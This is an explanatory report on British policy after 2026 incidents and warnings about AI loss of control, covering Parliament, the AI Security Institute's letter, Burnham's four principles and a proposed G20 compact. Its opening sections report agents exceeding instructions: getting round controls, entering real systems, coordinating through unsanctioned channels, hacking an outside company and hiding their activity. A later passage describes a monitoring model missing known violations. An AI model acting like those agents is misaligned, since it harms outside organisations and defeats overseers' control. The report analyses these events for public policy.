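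### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Narayan, the AI minister, described the incidents in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. They included cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute had reported. In each case, people gave an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The agent chose its own methods, some of which went well beyond what its operators intended. Agents got round technical controls and entered real systems they were not supposed to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel they were not meant to have. Some tried to get people outside the test to act in ways the operators had not intended.

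The best-known case involved OpenAI. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, described how OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, hacked into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and tried to hide what they were doing.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Researchers had run one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, but the agents' activity had been "sustained", so it had probably lasted longer than an hour.

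The Institute had given these agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do under permissive conditions. The agents had therefore not broken out of anything, but nobody had given them permission to act against outsiders.

Narayan cautioned that all the incidents arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He added that some test environments had faulty set-ups and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Operators had told some models that they were in a simulation, and the models continued to operate on that assumption after they reached the real internet. He concluded that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

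If known precautions would have been enough, that is reassuring about the technology, but it also means that two leading AI companies and the government's own testing body all failed to take them. Narayan also told MPs that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber security standards, so meeting those standards had not protected them. He expected that containing agents would require more demanding techniques as models improved.

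The incidents are good evidence that current agents, when poorly contained, will sometimes act against real targets without permission. They are weaker evidence for loss of control as the 2023 discussion paper described it, because an agent may attack an outside system just to finish an exercise, without any tendency to resist its operators, and the Institute's staff were able to stop theirs. Nor can we estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use from ten runs out of 122, because ordinary users don't work under those conditions.

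Still, the incidents weaken one reason for staying calm, which was that most earlier evidence came from artificial experiments, often with instructions that encouraged the bad behaviour. In the summer of 2026, agents misbehaved in ways their operators had not anticipated, and this affected real organisations.

### Pressure from Parliament

The government first treated the incidents as a security problem. In his September statement, Narayan called them "new security challenges" and promised to work with the security minister on whether Britain's cyber security framework needed clearer or stronger protections for autonomous systems. He did not use the phrase "loss of control" in the statement, but he warned that public safety and national security would be at significant risk if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. He used the phrase five weeks later, when he told Parliament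 about plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

MPs were already asking for more than guidance. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan three days before his statement. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what duties companies had to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them.

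In his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan said he wanted machines that help scientists, care workers and businesses and, "above all, machines that leave us, human beings, in charge". He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but these had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

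The comparison doesn't fit his case well, because Britain in 2026 had almost the opposite problem. The Institute had more than a hundred technical experts, but there was no law on frontier models for anyone to enforce. That same afternoon, AISI wrote in its paper on best practice for developers that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

Byrne's committee took evidence the next day from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of four AI companies, and finally from the Institute and senior officials. Byrne announced a long-term inquiry in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) and said that companies should not be free "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

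The inquiry's first report came out on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that "misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks and other harms" may outpace people's ability to understand and reduce them. The committee had Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, so the concern was not confined to one party. They identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including:

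- no legal power to get access to models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no duty to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models before release.

The last gap is the most relevant to the summer's incidents, which happened during testing and development. A law that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late. The committee also argued that cooperation without legal backing would not guarantee action when the Institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

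*Guardrails for growth* is a select committee report, so it does not bind ministers. It shows that a cross-party group of MPs now regarded loss of control as a reason to legislate, but it contains no technical evidence of its own that the risk had grown.

### The Institute's letter

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee before Downing Street published it on the afternoon of 30 November.

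In the first, as transcribed by Byrne, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. In the extreme case, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

Suppose a company's model could design and train its successor in half the time the company's researchers would need. The successor, being a better researcher, might build the next model even faster. People would have less time in each round to check a model before it built the next, and a fault in one model could carry over into later ones.

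The directors' main conclusion, in the second passage, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development continued on its current path, and that this might lead to serious harm. They stressed that they were still very unsure about this.

*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those are Burnham's own words, spoken between the two passages. The difference matters because the directors had been more careful than the prime minister.

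The Straits Times reported that the directors also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Institute had made much the same point in its May 2025 research agenda. The judgement about pace was newer, as was the claim that AI's role in building AI was already affecting it.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures behind that judgement. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts for safety violations, which helps show whether companies can rely on AI to supervise other AI. The model missed known violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the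 written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

The letter compares how quickly models are improving with how quickly oversight is. The Institute can time how quickly models improve at a set of tasks, as it does in cyber security, but there is no such simple measure for oversight, so the directors had to rely on judgement. The letter is therefore strong evidence of what the Institute's leaders told the prime minister, and moderate evidence about the risk itself, since they had access to unreleased models and results that few outsiders see.

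### Doubts about the warning

Some people suspect that such warnings are partly advertising. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, described a debate that ranged "from the end of humanity to claims of 'marketing hype' pre-IPO", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A company about to hold an IPO, its first sale of shares to the public, may gain if investors think its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Jones did not take a side, but he thought governments should step in either way and called for a treaty.

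The suspicion has some basis in Burnham's case. He told the committee that conversations with the AI companies had partly prompted his intervention. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. The companies also supply the figures on how much research AI does, and only they can count it. The Institute sells nothing, but a public body that warns about a risk can also benefit from a larger budget to study it.

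But the hype theory explains little about the summer's incidents, because the Institute had nothing to gain from announcing that agents it was responsible for had acted against outsiders. If the problem is that companies are the only source for important figures, that is a reason to let someone else check those figures, as Burnham proposed.

A different objection is that the science is too unsettled to justify new rules. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued this in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, apparently about Sunak's 2023 speech. He thought it premature to regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats" when researchers disagreed so much, and wanted attention on fake news and fraud. In October 2026 Rough still recorded disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The directors'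 repeated references to uncertainty are consistent with that, and they did not predict a catastrophe. Most of what Burnham later proposed (reporting, outside checks and a way for people to intervene) would be useful even if one never happened.

The letter probably did not change Burnham's mind by itself, and looks more like part of the preparation for his announcement than the cause of it. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The letter reached him the day before the hearing, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking.

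### The four principles of 30 November

Burnham presented his principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails. The table combines his words to the committee with the summary from the Prime Minister's Office.

| Principle | What it would mean | Closest 2023 category |
|---|---|---|
| Control at every level | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Loss of control |
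| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Any of the three |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies | Any of the three |
| AI for good | AI benefits science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Misuse |

The first principle covers only loss of control, and misuse appears only in the last, alongside the benefits of AI. This reverses the order in the summit introduction of September 2023, which listed misuse first and gave the two equal standing. The discussion paper's caveat that catastrophic loss of control was hypothetical is also gone. Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

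Burnham's account of recursive self-improvement also differed slightly from the Institute's. The directors wrote about AI that builds better AI without human involvement, while Burnham's published statement referred to systems that could build themselves without human control. An owner can still control a factory that runs overnight with nobody in it, if the owner can inspect what it makes and turn it off. The directors were very uncertain whether people could keep that kind of control over self-improving AI.

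The 2023 category included the gradual handover of decisions to AI. This risk had become less prominent, but recursive self-improvement makes it relevant again. In the summer's incidents, agents got round controls. But a company that lets AI do a growing share of its research because AI is faster gives up control gradually, even if the AI resists no one.

The principles cover societal harms least. Burnham hoped that AI would create good jobs, but the principles do not name job losses, bias or a degraded information environment as risks. The promise that AI will be a "force for good, not harm" is too general to count as naming any of them. Narayan had gone further in October by acknowledging people's anxiety about their jobs.

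On 14 September 2026, after an inquiry with ten oral evidence sessions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report describes harms that people were already suffering and that such an approach could miss. Public bodies and companies used AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and to recognise faces in public places without consent. The committee found that the government had concentrated on growth but had taken important steps on some risks, "especially around national security".

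Burnham addressed the principles of transparency and outside checks to the companies that develop frontier AI, while many of the committee's cases involve the prisons, employers and other organisations that use it. Those principles could in theory help with these harms too, but an inspector inside an AI laboratory would be unlikely to find out that a warehouse was disciplining staff based on a faulty program's output. The committee wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

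### A safety risk abroad and a security risk at home

In his announcement, Burnham returned to the word "safety", which ministers had removed from the Institute's name. He wanted an agreement on "AI safety", and his office promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. He also credited Rishi Sunak with founding the Institute. In these passages he treated loss of control as a risk that did not depend on an enemy or a criminal.

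The domestic part of the same announcement was about security and covered the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a review of departments' cyber defences, and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. Burnham said the speed and nature of that attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was unfinished. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

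Those figures are evidence of misuse rather than loss of control, since people carried out the attacks. A rise in reports may also partly reflect victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement. MPs who heard about the attacks and the Institute's letter in the same answer could easily have taken them as signs of the same problem.

Loss of control and criminal use of AI overlap in practice, since an agent that enters a hospital's network on its own may exploit the same weakness as a criminal who uses an agent to do so. Britain's security services had also considered harm from AI that no human adversary was directing. In a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5 said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

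Ministers described loss of control as a safety risk when addressing other governments, but relied mostly on security policy to deal with it at home. The new AI cabinet committee could connect the two approaches, because Burnham will chair it. Its stated purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, so economic growth could dominate its meetings.

### The Manchester Compact

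Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. In September, when he first proposed using the presidency to negotiate a global agreement, he presented Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, whose companies develop most of the leading models, so a G20 deal could cover developers that a British law could not.

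American support was doubtful from the start. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that three weeks before Burnham's September proposal, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The four principles do not require a new international body, which may make them easier for Washington to accept. In November Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Donald Trump, so he may have thought he could win American support.

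On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the willing" for AI, 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, described a plan that would have to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, all on a very tight timetable. An agreement among willing countries would be easier to reach, but it would achieve much less if either of the two main AI powers stayed out.

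The timetable also affects the dispute over binding law. Two days after Burnham's appearance, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation at home. There is a reasonable argument for this order. Narayan had pointed out that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, so Britain can't isolate itself from them. British rules alone would also do little about a dangerous model that a foreign company kept in its own laboratory.

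But G20 leaders will not hold their summit under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait that long to act. Byrne's committee had recommended both international cooperation and domestic law, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Without waiting for other countries, Britain could require companies to report incidents that affect British organisations. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety. As Rough explains, that power particularly concerns illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by October.

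The next step was the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami, on 14 and 15 December according to Faisal, where the United States would hand the presidency to Britain. Before the meeting, the Institute was to publish details of proposed international standards for discussion. It had said in October that it wanted to develop good practice with the industry and did not want to make it compulsory. Even if the standards win support in Miami, companies will not have to follow them unless governments write them into law.
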